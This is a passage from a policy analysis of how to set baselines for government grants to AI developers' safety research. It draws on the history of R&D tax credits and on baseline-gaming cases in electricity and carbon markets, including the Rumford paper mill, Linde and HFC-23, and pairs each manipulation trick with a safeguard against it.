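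A ratio to total R&D rewards a company for giving safety a larger share of its research. The developer in the table gets nothing because its total R&D quadrupled while its safety research only slightly more than tripled. For a developer above such a baseline, an extra $100 of capability research would raise the baseline by $6 and cut the grant by $1.50. A ratio to sales depends more on luck. If sales rise quickly, the baseline can rise faster than a laboratory can hire researchers, and if sales slump, a firm can start to earn grants without doing any more safety research. Either ratio goes out of date when the business changes, for example if a research laboratory becomes a large seller of AI services.

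A baseline set at the industry average doesn't depend on a firm's own past spending, so it works for new companies and doesn't reduce a developer's grant because of its earlier research. But developers below the average get no grant, and they may have the most room to improve. This baseline also causes a problem when there are few firms. With five developers of equal size, each firm's baseline might be the average spending of the other four, and its grant 25 percent of its spending above that baseline. If all five are above their baselines and one spends an extra dollar on safety research, its grant rises by 25 cents. The baseline of each of the other four also rises by 25 cents, so together they lose 25 cents in grants. The industry therefore gets no extra grant money by doing more research, and five companies could easily notice that.

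### How a rolling average takes back the grant

Under a three-year average, a dollar spent this year raises the baseline by a third of a dollar in each of the next three years. At a rate of c, the firm earns c now and loses c/3 three times. Let d be the value today of a dollar received next year, which is 1/1.1 at a 10% discount rate. Then

marginal incentive = c[1 − (d + d² + d³)/3]

With c at 25%, the later losses are worth 20.7 cents today, which leaves a net gain of 4.3 cents. The grant works like an interest-free loan of 25 cents that the firm repays over three years. If the firm didn't discount the future at all, the grant would give it no incentive to do more research.

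A longer memory helps a little. A baseline equal to last year's spending leaves an incentive of 2.3%, and a five-year average leaves 6%. Taking only a fraction of the average helps more. The United States has a second version of its research credit, the alternative simplified credit, which pays 14% of spending above half of the three-year average. A dollar now raises each later baseline by a sixth of a dollar, so the incentive is

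14% × [1 − (d + d² + d³)/6] = 8.2%

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, puts the incentive from the same credit at 4.6% in its 2009 review, *Tax Policy*. That figure accounts for a tax deduction the firm gave up in return for the credit, and it doesn't discount the later losses.

These results assume that the firm spends more than its baseline every year. If it doesn't, the incentive can be much larger or can turn negative. The original American credit, from 1981, also set a minimum baseline of half of current spending. A firm that spent more than twice its ordinary baseline therefore earned credit on only half of each further dollar.

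| Spending this year | Spending in the next three years | Marginal incentive at 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Above the baseline | Above the baseline | 4.3% |
| Above the baseline | Below the baseline | 25% |
| Below the baseline | Below the baseline | 0% |
| Below the baseline | Above the baseline | −20.7% |
| More than twice the baseline | Above the baseline, but less than twice | −8.2% |

A firm that is below its baseline this year but expects to recover does best to delay research, because a dollar spent now earns no grant and reduces its later grants by almost 21 cents. The last row describes a developer that triples its safety team in one year and then grows slowly, a plausible path for a company that has just begun to take safety seriously.

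A rolling average can also cost more than a flat match that gives the same incentive. Suppose a firm's spending grows at a steady rate g, and write x for 1/(1 + g). The grant then comes to this share of the firm's spending:

c[1 − (x + x² + x³)/3]

This is the formula for the marginal incentive with the growth rate in place of the discount rate. If the firm grows at 10% a year and discounts at 10%, the grant costs 4.3% of its spending and gives an incentive of 4.3%, just as a flat 4.3% match would. If the firm grows more slowly, the rolling average costs less than the flat match. But if it grows at 50% a year and there is no floor, the grant costs 13.3% of spending for the same 4.3% incentive, which the flat match would give for less than a third of the money. AI developers have been growing far faster than 10% a year, so a plain rolling average is close to the worst choice for them.

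### The ratchet effect

Economists knew of this problem in factories before they encountered it in tax law. Bhaskar's *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined* recounts that a Soviet factory that met or exceeded its plan got a higher target the following year, so its manager had reason to hold back. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, modeled the factory's choice over many periods as a tradeoff between a bigger reward now and harder targets later. A baseline set by a rolling average of past spending creates the same tradeoff, because spending more this year raises the baseline in later years.

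A fixed baseline can have the same effect if firms expect the government to revise it later. Suppose the government fixes the baseline for five years, but firms expect their average spending over those years to become the baseline for the next five. The marginal incentive is then about 12% for a dollar spent in the first year and only 6% for a dollar spent in the fifth, instead of 25%. To provide the full incentive, the government has to commit to not using spending under the scheme to set later baselines.

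How strongly people respond to ratchets is less certain. Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011) ran laboratory experiments for *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* and found a substantial effect when workers and firms had no alternative partners, but almost none when there was competition in the labour market. A developer has few alternatives to its own government's grant, so its position is closer to the case without competition. But Matejka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer (2020) show in *The Ratchet Effect* that the tests used in earlier research could indicate a ratchet effect where none existed.

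### The American credit with a rolling baseline, 1981 to 1989

The US research tax credit has used several baselines for the same kind of spending, so it is the closest thing to an experiment in baseline design. Because it covers business R&D in general, it shows how the formulas work but not how AI companies would respond to them.

In 1981 Congress offered firms a tax credit worth 25% of their qualified research spending above a rolling three-year average. Economists soon doubted that it did much. Eisner, Albert and Sullivan (1984) compared research that qualified for the credit with research that didn't. *Do Tax Credits Stimulate R&D Spending?* (Rao 2013) reports their finding that qualified research grew 25.7 percentage points faster between 1980 and 1981, but that the difference was no longer statistically significant in 1982. The one-year jump could partly reflect firms relabelling old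 work. The comparison also assumes that both kinds of research would have grown equally without the credit, which nobody could check.

*A Dynamic Analysis of the Research and Experimentation Credit* (Altshuler 1988) used tax returns to estimate what the credit was worth on an additional dollar of research spending, and found that the 1981 average was less than a tenth of the advertised rate. *R&D Tax Policy During the 1980s* (Hall 1993) gives Altshuler's figure as 1.3%, or 2.3% when firms are weighted by how much research they do. The average was this low partly because some firms owed too little tax to use the credit.

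GAO's *Tax Policy and Administration* (1989) estimated that between 1981 and 1985 the research tax credit produced $1 billion to $2.5 billion of extra research and cost $7 billion in lost tax. It concluded that a fixed base, raised each year in line with the national economy, would give firms a stronger incentive than the moving average did.

Hall's estimate for the same credit was much more favorable, at about $2 billion of extra research a year for about $1 billion of lost tax. The two studies found roughly the same small incentive, which GAO put at 3% to 5% and Hall at yearly averages of 2% to 5% for 1981 to 1989. They differed on how strongly firms respond to it. GAO assumed an elasticity of 0.2 to 0.5, while Hall used the accounts of about 1,000 manufacturers a year to estimate one of 0.8 to 1.5 in the short run and 2 to 2.7 in the long run, though the long-run figures were imprecise.

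Other estimates from the period are also high. According to Rao, Hines found short-run elasticities of 1.2 to 1.6 by studying a different tax rule, on how multinational companies allocate their research costs between countries. Using confidential tax returns for 1981 to 1991, Rao found in a draft that a 10% cut in the cost of research raised research as a share of sales by 11% in the short run. In the published version, Rao (2016), the increase is nearly 20%. If firms respond this strongly, a badly designed baseline forgoes a lot of research, because a 25% incentive would have raised research far more than a 4% one.

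### The 1989 switch to research intensity

From 1990, Congress replaced the rolling average with a baseline tied to sales. A firm's baseline became its 1984–88 ratio of research spending to sales, capped at 16%, multiplied by its average sales over the previous four years. Spending more on research in one year therefore no longer raised a firm's later baselines. The baseline still could not be less than half of current research spending, and the credit rate had by then fallen to 20%.

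Gupta, Hwang and Schmidt (2004) quote the Senate Finance Committee's reasons for tying the baseline to sales in *R&D Spending Fools?*. The committee argued that businesses often set research budgets as a fixed percentage of sales, so sales were a fair guide to what a firm would have spent anyway. It also argued that firms in booming industries would earn nothing just for growing, firms in slow ones could still earn credits, and inflation would raise both research spending and the baseline.

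Hall's figures show what the new formula gained and lost.

| Year | Average effective credit rate | Firms with a negative rate | Firms below their baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1981 | 3.0% | 17.9% | 19.3% |
| 1985 | 5.0% | 21.0% | 21.5% |
| 1989 | 2.2% | 30.6% | 25.4% |
| 1990 | 7.7% | 0% | 38.2% |
| 1991 | 7.5% | 0% | 40.1% |

Before the reform, most firms had only a weak incentive. Within a year, the average incentive more than tripled and the negative rates disappeared, but the share of firms below their baselines, which had no incentive, rose from a quarter to two-fifths.

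Hall worked from published accounts, which include research that doesn't qualify for the credit. Rao compared such accounts with the same firms' tax returns, in a small sample of 686 yearly records. For 1981, the accounts implied that 11.8% of firms had negative rates, while the tax returns showed 45.6%. In most later years, the accounts overstated this share. The tax returns also show that the average cost of research rose modestly when the new baseline took effect, while the accounts suggested no rise. The direction of the 1989 reform's effect on the average firm is therefore less certain than Hall's table suggests.

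Gupta, Hwang and Schmidt (2011), in *Structural Change in the Research and Experimentation Tax Credit*, also relied on company accounts. They found that fewer firms were eligible after the reform, but high-technology firms gained relative to others. Between 1986–89 and 1990–94, median research intensity rose by about 16% in high-technology firms and 9% in other firms. For firms that qualified, they estimated $2.08 of extra research per dollar of lost tax revenue. Comparing two periods can't fully separate the effect of the new baseline from other changes in American industry, and firms that qualify for an incremental credit are by definition firms whose research is growing.

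### How the fixed baseline went stale

GAO reviewed the credit again in 2009 and found that firms were still using ratios from 1984–88. Few of these ratios still had any relation to what a firm would have spent without the credit. In 2005, 71% of claimants had baselines so far below their current spending that the floor applied. At the floor, each extra dollar of research raised the baseline by 50 cents and so earned half the usual credit.

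After allowing for the lost tax deduction, the incentive was 13% for firms above the floor, 6.5% for firms at the floor and zero for firms below their baselines. Yet the firms at the floor got the larger subsidy, 6.5% of their total research spending compared with 4.1%, and more than half of it was windfall. Firms also had to prove what they had spent in the mid-1980s, under definitions that Congress and the Treasury had since changed, and many no longer had the records.

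The simplified credit, available from 2006, removed the need for old records but brought back the ratchet, by which spending more now raises a firm's later baselines. GAO simulated the credit's effect on a group of the largest claimants, using their returns for 2003 and 2004. If each had picked whichever formula paid it more, the average incentive would have fallen from around 8% to around 6%, while the cost to the government would have risen by 17% to 29%. The better-paying formula was often the one with the weaker incentive, so an AI safety scheme should not let developers choose between baselines.

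GAO recommended that Congress abolish the old formula and give the simplified credit a minimum baseline of half of current spending, which under most assumptions would have provided the same incentive at slightly lower cost. It also tested baselines of 75% and 100% of the three-year average in place of 50%. These would have reduced the windfall but left many more of the large firms with negative incentives. As a compromise, GAO considered giving new baselines only to firms whose existing ones were badly outdated, but a firm close to the threshold for a new baseline would then have had a strong reason not to increase its research.

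Congress has kept both formulas, but it did address another weakness. The credit had always been temporary, and by 2009 Congress had extended it 13 times, often after it had expired. Hall argues that short-lived incentives do little for research, because scientists are costly to hire and let go and firms prefer steady budgets. Congress made the credit permanent in 2015 (Congressional Research Service, *Research Tax Credit*, 2016). A safety grant that a legislature renews each year would have the same weakness as the temporary credit.

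### Countries that dropped or diluted their baselines

Several countries have moved from subsidizing increases in R&D to subsidizing its full volume. Until 2007, France gave firms 10% of all their research spending plus 40% of any increase over a two-year average. The rates add up to 50%, but the rolling baseline offset most of the 40%, and at a 10% discount rate the incentive for extra spending was about 15%. In 2008 France switched to a flat 30% on the first €100 million and 5% beyond that. The new credit was simpler and doubled the incentive for most firms, but its annual cost more than doubled. Because the reform also changed the rates and limits, the rise in claims doesn't show what dropping the baseline achieved. A developer that already spends more than €100 million on research gets 5% of each additional euro.

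Ireland's credit, which began in 2004, paid only for spending above the firm's level in 2003. A company that had done no research in Ireland that year had a baseline of zero and earned the credit on all its research spending there, while one with a long-established laboratory earned it only on increases. This difference became harder to justify as 2003 receded. The government first exempted a small amount of spending from the comparison, then abolished the base year from 2015.

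Subsidizing all of a firm's research, rather than only the increase, can weaken its incentive to do more. From 2015 Italy gave firms a credit for research spending above their 2012–14 average, at a basic rate of 25% that rose to 50% in 2017. In 2020 it replaced this with a 12% credit on all eligible research. For a firm that had been earning the 50% rate and was below the spending limits, the credit on an extra euro of research fell from 50 cents to 12. Firms whose baseline was more than 76% of their current spending gained from the change, because 12% of the total was more than 50% of the increase.

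Japan relied on an incremental credit for decades before it introduced a volume credit in 2003. Since 2017 it has combined the two in one credit on all R&D, with a rate that rises when a company's spending grows relative to the previous three years. Spain and Portugal pay one rate on all research and a higher rate on the increase.

A 2014 study for the European Commission favoured volume-based credits, arguing that incremental ones encourage firms to shift the timing of their research and cost more to administer and claim. Appelt and colleagues found lower uptake of incremental relief in OECD countries, which fits that view. But these arguments are weaker for a handful of frontier developers, because a baseline avoids windfall payments far larger than the cost of a few auditors.

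### Maintenance of effort in American school funding

The best-known maintenance-of-effort conditions are in American school funding, where the federal government wants its money to add to local spending rather than replace it.

The Elementary and Secondary Education Act, the main federal schools law, generally requires a school district to keep its state and local spending at or above 90% of the previous year's level, either in total or per pupil. A district that falls short loses federal money in proportion to the gap if it also fell short in any of the previous five years. The government can waive the rule after a natural disaster or a sharp fall in revenue.

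The law on special education is stricter and allows no general 10% margin. It has exceptions, for instance when an experienced teacher retires, when fewer children need the service, or when the district has finished paying for costly equipment. If a district fails the test, the following year's requirement is the amount the district should have spent, so it can't lower its baseline by breaking the rule.

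Each law has a weakness that a safety scheme would inherit. With a 10% margin measured against the previous year, a developer could cut its safety research by 10% every year, pass each test, and after five years be doing 59% of what it did at the start. A rule without a margin turns every temporary increase into a permanent obligation, which recreates the ratchet effect. Measuring a 10% margin against a fixed starting level avoids both problems, as long as that level doesn't become too old.

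The penalty matters as much as the margin. Suppose a developer has a baseline of $100 million, a margin of 10% and a fixed grant of $2.2 million. If it spends $85 million, which is $5 million below the allowed minimum, a proportional penalty takes 5.6% of the grant, or about $120,000. That is far less than the $5 million it saves. Losing the whole grant under an all-or-nothing rule might persuade it to spend more, but would also give it a strong motive to relabel $5 million of other work, as Chinese firms did near the InnoCom thresholds. Either rule therefore needs a fairly large grant to work, and the all-or-nothing rule also needs close audits.

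### A baseline for safety spending

Spending on AI safety is new, grows fast and comes in lumps, so it is harder to fit to a baseline than ordinary R&D.

AI safety research is new, so few companies can have consistent records of what they spent on it. The agency would have to reconstruct the baseline from payroll, invoices and computing logs, using the same definition of safety research that it applies to current claims. If the definition changes, the agency would have to recalculate the baseline as well. The reference year should have ended before anyone expected the scheme, so that companies could not have adjusted their spending to it.

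Spending becomes uneven when a developer buys a large block of computing for one set of experiments. One company might spend $30 million every year, while another spends $90 million every third year and nothing in between. Both average $30 million a year. Under a 25% grant with a three-year rolling baseline, the steady company gets nothing, while the other gets $15 million every third year. Rao's draft found no sign that American firms timed their research to collect more credit, but the formula rewards uneven spending even when firms don't plan it. The simplest fix is to compare totals over several years. With a fixed baseline of $30 million a year and a settlement every three years, neither company would receive a grant until its three-year total passed $90 million.

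Growth in spending is the most expensive problem in setting a baseline. The next table shows a developer that spent $20 million on safety research last year and already plans to increase that spending by 50% a year for five years, as it has in the past. Any grant money it receives for this planned research is a windfall.

| Baseline for a 25% grant | Windfall over five years | Marginal incentive |
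|---|---|---|
| None (a plain match) | $98.9 million | 25% |
| Fixed at last year's $20 million | $73.9 million | 25% |
| Fixed at $20 million, then rising by 30% a year | $40.1 million | 25% |
| Three-year rolling average | $52.5 million | 4.3% |
| Half of the three-year rolling average | $75.7 million | 14.6% |

*The rolling baselines have no floor, and the firm expects the scheme to continue.*

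A baseline that starts from a fixed amount and rises on a published schedule works best here. GAO favoured this idea in 1989, but with the baseline growing at the rate of the national economy rather than at a rate suited to AI. Because the firm can't change the schedule, spending more now doesn't raise its later baseline, and the government avoids paying for much of the growth that would have happened anyway.

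The risk is choosing the wrong growth rate. A developer that plans to increase its safety spending by only 20% a year would be below the 30% schedule from the start and would probably ignore the scheme. If the schedule rose by 15% a year instead, that developer would stay above the baseline, but the faster developer's windfall would rise to about $60 million. Given how much a government loses when a baseline is slightly too high, the lower rate is safer. The agency could base the schedule on how fast research budgets grew across the industry before the scheme began, but it should publish the schedule in advance and not revise it in response to what companies spend on safety.

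A schedule still needs a starting point, and new firms have no past spending to base it on. With a baseline of zero, the grant matches all their research spending, which repeats Ireland's unequal treatment of old and new laboratories and may tempt established companies to move work into new ones. The American formula assumes a start-up's ratio of research to sales is 3% for its first five years with both research and sales, then gradually replaces this with the firm's actual ratio by the eleventh. For an AI laboratory with large research costs and almost no sales, 3% of sales is close to nothing. The shift to the actual ratio also brings back the ratchet, since research in the middle years raises the later baseline. The simplified credit instead pays 6% of all research spending to a firm that had none in the previous three years, less than half the normal rate.

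A safety scheme could copy that last approach. New firms would get a plain match at about half the normal share for a fixed number of years. The agency would then set each firm's baseline by what developers of similar size were spending when the scheme began, not by the firm's own early research. A start-up that invested heavily in safety from its first day would face the same baseline as one that didn't.

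## How firms can manipulate projects, dates and baselines, and how to guard against it

A firm that knows how the government will calculate its grant can arrange its budgets, dates and company structure to get a larger one. Unlike relabelling other work as safety research, the tricks below work even when every project is genuine. The best-documented cases come from electricity and carbon markets, not from AI or research grants.

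### Tricks under a matching grant

The simplest trick is to pad the budget. If the agency pays a 50% share of an approved estimate, a firm can budget $10 million for a project that will cost $8 million. It then receives $5 million instead of $4 million and pays only $3 million itself.

A firm can also claim the same cost twice. Suppose two agencies that don't compare records each pay half the cost of a $10 million project. The firm then pays nothing, and if each agency paid 60%, the firm would make a $2 million profit.

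A start-up that has to raise its match from outside may get the money from a company with the same owner. Suppose a cloud company puts $10 million into its sister laboratory's project, the government adds $10 million, and the laboratory spends all $20 million on computing from the cloud company. If the computing costs $8 million to supply, the two companies together have spent $8 million and received $10 million from the government.

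The hardest manipulation to catch is presenting planned work as new. A developer that has already decided to run a $20 million project next year can put off signing anything until it has applied for a grant. It then meets the rule that work must not have begun, and receives $10 million for a project it already planned to run.

| Trick | Designs affected | What an auditor would see | Rule that blocks it |
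|---|---|---|---|
| Padded budget | Any grant paid on estimates | Final costs that match the estimate almost exactly | Pay on audited cost, with the estimate as a ceiling |
| Same cost claimed twice | Any grant paid on costs | One invoice, or one researcher's hours, in two claims | A shared register of claims and a limit on combined public money |
| Match from a related company | Matching grants | Money that soon returns to the contributor | Treat the group as one company and price its internal sales at cost |
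| Planned work presented as new | Matching grants for new projects | Budget papers or chip reservations older than the application | Pay only for what goes beyond the earlier plans |

The case of Big River Steel, a mill in Arkansas, shows how a firm can be paid for doing what it already planned to do. The regional grid operator paid large customers to use less electricity than a baseline. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates wholesale power markets in the United States, found that between 2016 and 2022 the mill ran almost exactly as it would have without the scheme. According to FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2023), the mill offered "cuts" for times when it expected its equipment to be off anyway. From mid-2020 it also offered cuts of 100 megawatts on most other days, in case its consumption happened to fall.

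The grid operator paid about $21 million for these reductions. The mill and the utility that handled its offers agreed to return all of it, and the mill paid a $6 million penalty without admitting or denying a violation. When FERC set the penalty, it considered that the grid operator's own staff had given a presentation suggesting that planned outages could qualify. A safety agency would have the same trouble if it left the meaning of "new" to informal advice.

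A much larger case raises the same question of cause. In April 2026 FERC ordered American Efficient, an energy company, to pay $722 million in penalties and return $410 million. FERC commissioner See (2026) says the company bought sales data on products such as efficient light bulbs for mere cents, then claimed payment for the energy those products saved. SEJ's *Feds Fine Durham-Based Energy Efficiency Company $722 Million* reports that the company denies wrongdoing and that FERC must prove its case in federal court before it can collect.

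### Tricks under a baseline

A firm loses little by cutting its spending in the year that sets its baseline. The developer in the earlier examples gets value of 100 ln S million dollars from its research. If it cuts its spending from $100 million to $80 million for one year, it saves $20 million and gives up research worth $22.3 million to it, a net loss of $2.3 million. If that year then becomes the fixed baseline for a 25% incremental grant, the firm receives an extra $5 million a year, or $25 million over five years. The public loses $20 million of safety research in the year of the cut.

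Under a grant proportional to past spending, the firm would do the opposite and spend heavily in the base year.

Bunching moves work between years. A developer with a fixed baseline of $100 million gets nothing if it spends $100 million in each of two years. If it spends $60 million and then $140 million, the total is the same but the grant is $10 million.

A developer can also move staff to a new subsidiary. Suppose it spends exactly its $100 million baseline and shifts a $40 million team into a new company. If new companies start with a baseline of zero, the subsidiary collects $10 million a year. The parent falls far below its baseline but loses nothing, because it wasn't earning a grant anyway. Paying new firms half the normal share would only cut the gain to $5 million.

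A firm can also understate its past spending. A developer that counts its red-teamers (staff who attack a model to find its weaknesses) as safety researchers today might leave them out when it reconstructs its spending for the base year. If that lowers the baseline from $100 million to $70 million, the grant rises by $7.5 million a year.

Under a maintenance-of-effort condition, firms have an incentive to spend just enough to qualify. If the requirement is $100 million, a firm that would have spent $97 million can prepay $3 million for computing in the last week of the year and collect a $5 million grant. Chinese firms' spending similarly clustered just above the tax thresholds.

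| Trick | Designs affected | What an auditor would see | Rule that blocks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding back before the base period | Incremental grants and maintenance of effort | A dip in the base year, then a rebound | Use years that ended before anyone proposed the scheme |
| Bunching | Incremental grants settled yearly | Large prepayments on one side of the year-end | Compare totals over several years and count costs when the firm uses what it bought |
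| Moving staff to a subsidiary | Incremental grants | The same people and chips under a new name | Set one baseline for the whole group |
| Understating the past | Incremental grants and maintenance of effort | Jobs in today's claim that existed in the base year but are missing from it | Apply one definition to both periods |
| Just passing a threshold | Maintenance of effort | Claims barely above the line and a rush of late spending | Reduce the grant in proportion to any shortfall |

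### The paper mills and their adviser

From 2005 to 2012, New England's grid operator ran a programme that paid large customers to use less grid electricity at busy hours. It set each new customer's baseline as the customer's average use over the first five business days after approval. It then updated the baseline daily, leaving out days when it had accepted the customer's offer to cut. A customer whose offers were accepted every day could therefore keep its first baseline indefinitely.

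A paper mill in Rumford, Maine, normally generated nearly all its own electricity. According to FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013), the mill turned its generator down by 30 to 40 megawatts during the five days in July 2007 when its baseline was measured, and bought the missing power from the grid at a cost of about $120,000. It then resumed normal generation and offered to reduce its grid use nearly every working day, at the lowest price the rules allowed. Over six months, electricity consumers paid $3.3 million for reductions that never happened, of which the mill received $2.8 million.

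The plan came from Richard Silkman, an energy consultant. The mill's senior managers repeatedly asked whether it was legitimate, and Silkman and his firm, Competitive Energy Services, told them it was. The firm earned 5% of the payments, and the company that enrolled the mill kept another 10%.

Electricity meter readings made the manipulation easy to see afterwards. FERC's *Order Assessing Civil Penalty* (2013) describes how the mill's use of grid power jumped to between 30 and 45 megawatts shortly before 7 a.m. on each measured day, then fell back to between 5 and 10 megawatts at 6 p.m., when the programme's hours ended.

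A second Maine mill, Lincoln Paper and Tissue, did the same on a smaller scale. It turned down its generator by 3 megawatts, spent about $10,000 on replacement power and received $379,016, according to FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2016). The scheme stopped being profitable in February 2008, when the grid operator raised the minimum offer from $50 to $121 per megawatt-hour. The operator then accepted customers' offers less often, so their baselines began to change again.

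The grid operator's market monitors referred the matter to FERC, which opened its investigation in March 2008. FERC set large penalties but collected much less.

| Party | Received from the scheme | Penalty set in 2013 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rumford Paper | $2.84 million | $10 million | Settled for $3.04 million in total, because it was bankrupt |
| Lincoln Paper and Tissue | $379,016 | $5 million | Went bankrupt; FERC became a creditor for both sums |
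| Competitive Energy Services | $166,841 | $7.5 million | Settled in 2020 for $875,000, including repayment |
| Richard Silkman | Paid through the firm | $1.25 million | Settled in 2020 for $600,000 |

The Troutman Energy Report (2013), a law firm's newsletter, lists the original penalty on the consultancy, and FERC gives the final sums. The consultant and the consultancy had argued that FERC acted too late, but a federal court in Maine rejected that argument in January 2019 (Troutman Energy Report, 2019). They settled more than twelve years after the investigation began, and the Portland Press Herald's *Long-running dispute over regional energy market settled* (2020) reports that they had seven more years to pay.

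The consultancy said in a statement, reported by the journalist Tux Turkel, that it had broken no rule and that the programme had a design flaw. The programme did have a flaw, but FERC relied on a general ban on market manipulation, which covers schemes that the detailed rules fail to anticipate. Without such a ban, a safety subsidy might have to pay firms that exploited its formula while following it exactly.

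Rumford ended up paying only $200,000 more than it had taken. If a firm could count on the same outcome if caught, the trick would make money on average unless the chance of being caught was above about 89%, ignoring legal costs and damage to its reputation.

### A rolling baseline that a factory could reset

Later cases show that fixing the initial five days would not have been enough. Linde, an industrial gas company, ran a plant in Indiana under a different grid operator. That operator's formula averaged the plant's electricity use on certain days in the previous 45. This formula also normally ignored days on which the operator had accepted an offer. Linde worked out that running the plant hard for seven days would set a high baseline for the next 38.

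Between December 2019 and February 2022, the plant's high-use periods averaged 6.5 days and its paid low-use periods averaged 41 days, according to FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2024). From 2020, Linde ran some equipment purely to use more electricity and released the gases it produced into the air. Linde agreed to return $48.5 million and pay a $10.5 million penalty, while its utility returned $7.7 million. Both companies accepted the facts without admitting or denying a violation.

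Leaving paid days out of the baseline is meant to prevent a ratchet effect. But if a safety agency similarly left out any year in which a firm earned a grant, a developer could hold back its spending for one year, qualify every year afterwards and keep its low baseline for as long as the scheme lasted. A published baseline schedule avoids the ratchet without giving the firm this control over its baseline.

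### The waste gas HFC-23

Under the Kyoto Protocol's Clean Development Mechanism, companies in developing countries could cut greenhouse gases and sell the resulting credits to polluters in rich countries. About a third of the credits went to factories that destroyed HFC-23, a by-product of making the refrigerant HCFC-22. Each ton of HFC-23 destroyed earned 11,700 credits, because it was estimated to cause as much warming as 11,700 tons of carbon dioxide. The equipment cost around $13.6 million to install and very little to run, so the credits were worth far more than it cost to destroy the gas.

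*The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects* (Munnings, Leard and Bento, 2016) explains that, under the main versions of the rules, a factory's baseline was its highest HCFC-22 output in a base period multiplied by its lowest rate of waste gas, with the rate capped at 3%. The scheme became public in 2003, but the base period ran to the end of 2004, so factories had a year or more to raise their baselines. The paper cites earlier work by Wara that found evidence they did.

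The incentive continued after the base period. Schneider (2011) found in *Perverse incentives under the CDM* that factories produced significantly less HFC-23 when they couldn't claim credits for it, and that the scheme's rules seemed to be the main influence on their HCFC-22 output. EIA (2010), a campaign group, reported that several factories' annual output matched the amount eligible for credits. At least one factory sharply cut or stopped production once it had earned its maximum. The European Union barred companies in its carbon market from using HFC-23 credits after April 2013, and New Zealand had imposed a similar ban a few months earlier.

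But the scheme may not have raised emissions overall. Baselines stayed fixed while the industry grew, so some factories got no credit for gas they destroyed. Munnings and colleagues compared the baselines of 12 projects with three estimates of what the projects would have emitted without the scheme. Under the middle estimate, the factories earned credit for 5,926 tons of cuts that never happened, about the same as the 5,941 tons of real cuts that earned no credit.

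That near-perfect balance is sensitive to the estimate of expected emissions. The scheme gave credit for 7,977 tons too many under a lower estimate and 34,000 tons too few under a higher one. Even under the middle estimate, it gave credit for 2,736 tons too many if two factories that cut production sharply when they reached their limit would otherwise have emitted nothing. The middle estimate also depends on one expert's view of how fast a single factory might grow.

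The balance also depended on enormous profits from the credits, which led factories to join even when their baselines were too strict. A 25% incremental grant doesn't offer such profits. In the earlier example, the developer opted out once its baseline was about 15% too high. An AI safety scheme therefore can't expect strict baselines at some firms to make up for generous ones at others.

### When only the firms with flattering baselines join

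A baseline can cost the government money even if nobody manipulates it. Suppose a 25% incremental grant gives ten developers a baseline of $100 million each. Without the scheme, five would spend $80 million and five would spend $120 million, so the baseline is right on average. The five larger spenders join, raise their research spending to $160 million each and collect $15 million each. Of that, $5 million is a windfall for research they would have funded anyway, so the government pays $25 million in windfalls. The five smaller spenders have no incentive to do more research, because reaching the baseline would cost them more than the grant is worth.

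The errors would cancel out if all ten firms had to take part and pay 25 cents for every dollar they fell short of the baseline, though this would make the scheme partly a tax. Each of the smaller spenders would receive $5 million less than under an accurate baseline, which would offset the windfall to the larger ones.

The American market in sulphur dioxide permits provides evidence of this *adverse selection*, in which the firms that volunteer are those the terms happen to favour. A 1990 law created the acid rain programme, which required certain power plant units to hold a permit for every ton they emitted. Under its substitution provision, owners could volunteer other units, which then received permits too. A unit that got permits for 10,000 tons but was going to emit only 8,000 could sell the remaining 2,000 without reducing its emissions.

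Montero's *Voluntary compliance with market-based environment policy* reports that many units volunteered, and that most of them would have emitted less than their permits allowed even without the programme. The effect on the whole market was small because the volunteers were added to a much larger compulsory scheme. Participation in a voluntary grant scheme has no compulsory part, so the problem would not be diluted in this way.

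Voluntary entry also has a benefit, because some volunteers can cut emissions more cheaply than the units that have to take part. In *Volunteering for market-based environmental regulation*, Montero finds that the harm from adverse selection outweighed this benefit, partly because permits turned out to be cheap, which regulators could not have been sure of in advance.

*Optimal Design of a Phase-in Emissions Trading Program with Voluntary Compliance Options* (Montero, 1997) describes a trade-off for regulators who don't know each plant's costs or what it would have emitted without the program. A generous allocation brings in more plants that can cut emissions at low cost, but it also hands out more surplus permits. The regulator can escape this trade-off if it can also set the compulsory plants' allocations. A safety agency that deals only with volunteers doesn't have that option, so it has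 to accept missing some firms that could expand their research at low cost and paying for some research that firms would have done anyway.

### How far these cases apply to research

The electricity and carbon cases show that companies will spend money to distort a baseline when the reward is large enough, but not how often they do it, because investigators publish the cases they win or settle and miss others.

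Research is harder to measure than electricity use. A meter recorded the Rumford mill's consumption every hour, so its five unusual days stood out. If a laboratory delays hiring 30 safety researchers until after a base year, its records may show only that it filled the posts late. The laboratory could attribute the delay to a shortage of candidates, and that might be true. Computing logs are the closest equivalent to a meter, but they record how long the chips ran and don't explain why a developer postponed an experiment.

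Research is also harder to switch on and off. A mill can turn down a generator at 7 a.m. and turn it up again at 6 p.m., but a developer that lets its safety team shrink for a year may lose its best people to a rival. Holding back therefore costs more than the $2.3 million in the example, which counts only the value of the research missed that year. This added cost may help explain why Rao found no sign that American firms timed their research to collect more of the federal credit. The risk of losing staff will deter developers less as AI agents take over more of the work, because a developer can pause agents for a quarter without losing them.

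Factories in the HFC-23 case profited from every extra ton of waste gas, but a firm with a 25% subsidy share still pays 75 cents of each real dollar it spends. It therefore has no reason to run useless research just to collect the grant, unless it has padded its costs or is trying to pass a threshold.

### What each defence costs

The most effective defence is to set the baseline from years that ended before anyone publicly proposed the scheme, rather than before the law passed, because firms can read draft bills. Munnings and colleagues recommend the same for carbon projects. The drawback is that the baseline is out of date from the start. A developer whose safety spending grows by 50% a year goes from $20 million to $67.5 million in three years. If the grant covers 25% of spending above the baseline, a baseline three years out of date would give the developer a windfall of almost $12 million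 in the first year. Raising the baseline on a published schedule removes much of this windfall.

Old base years also exclude honest newcomers. The carbon scheme barred factories that had not operated for at least three years of the base period. This stopped anyone from building a factory just to earn credits, but it also meant the scheme did nothing to cut waste gas from newer factories. A comparable rule for AI would exclude laboratories founded since the base years, so those laboratories need separate terms.

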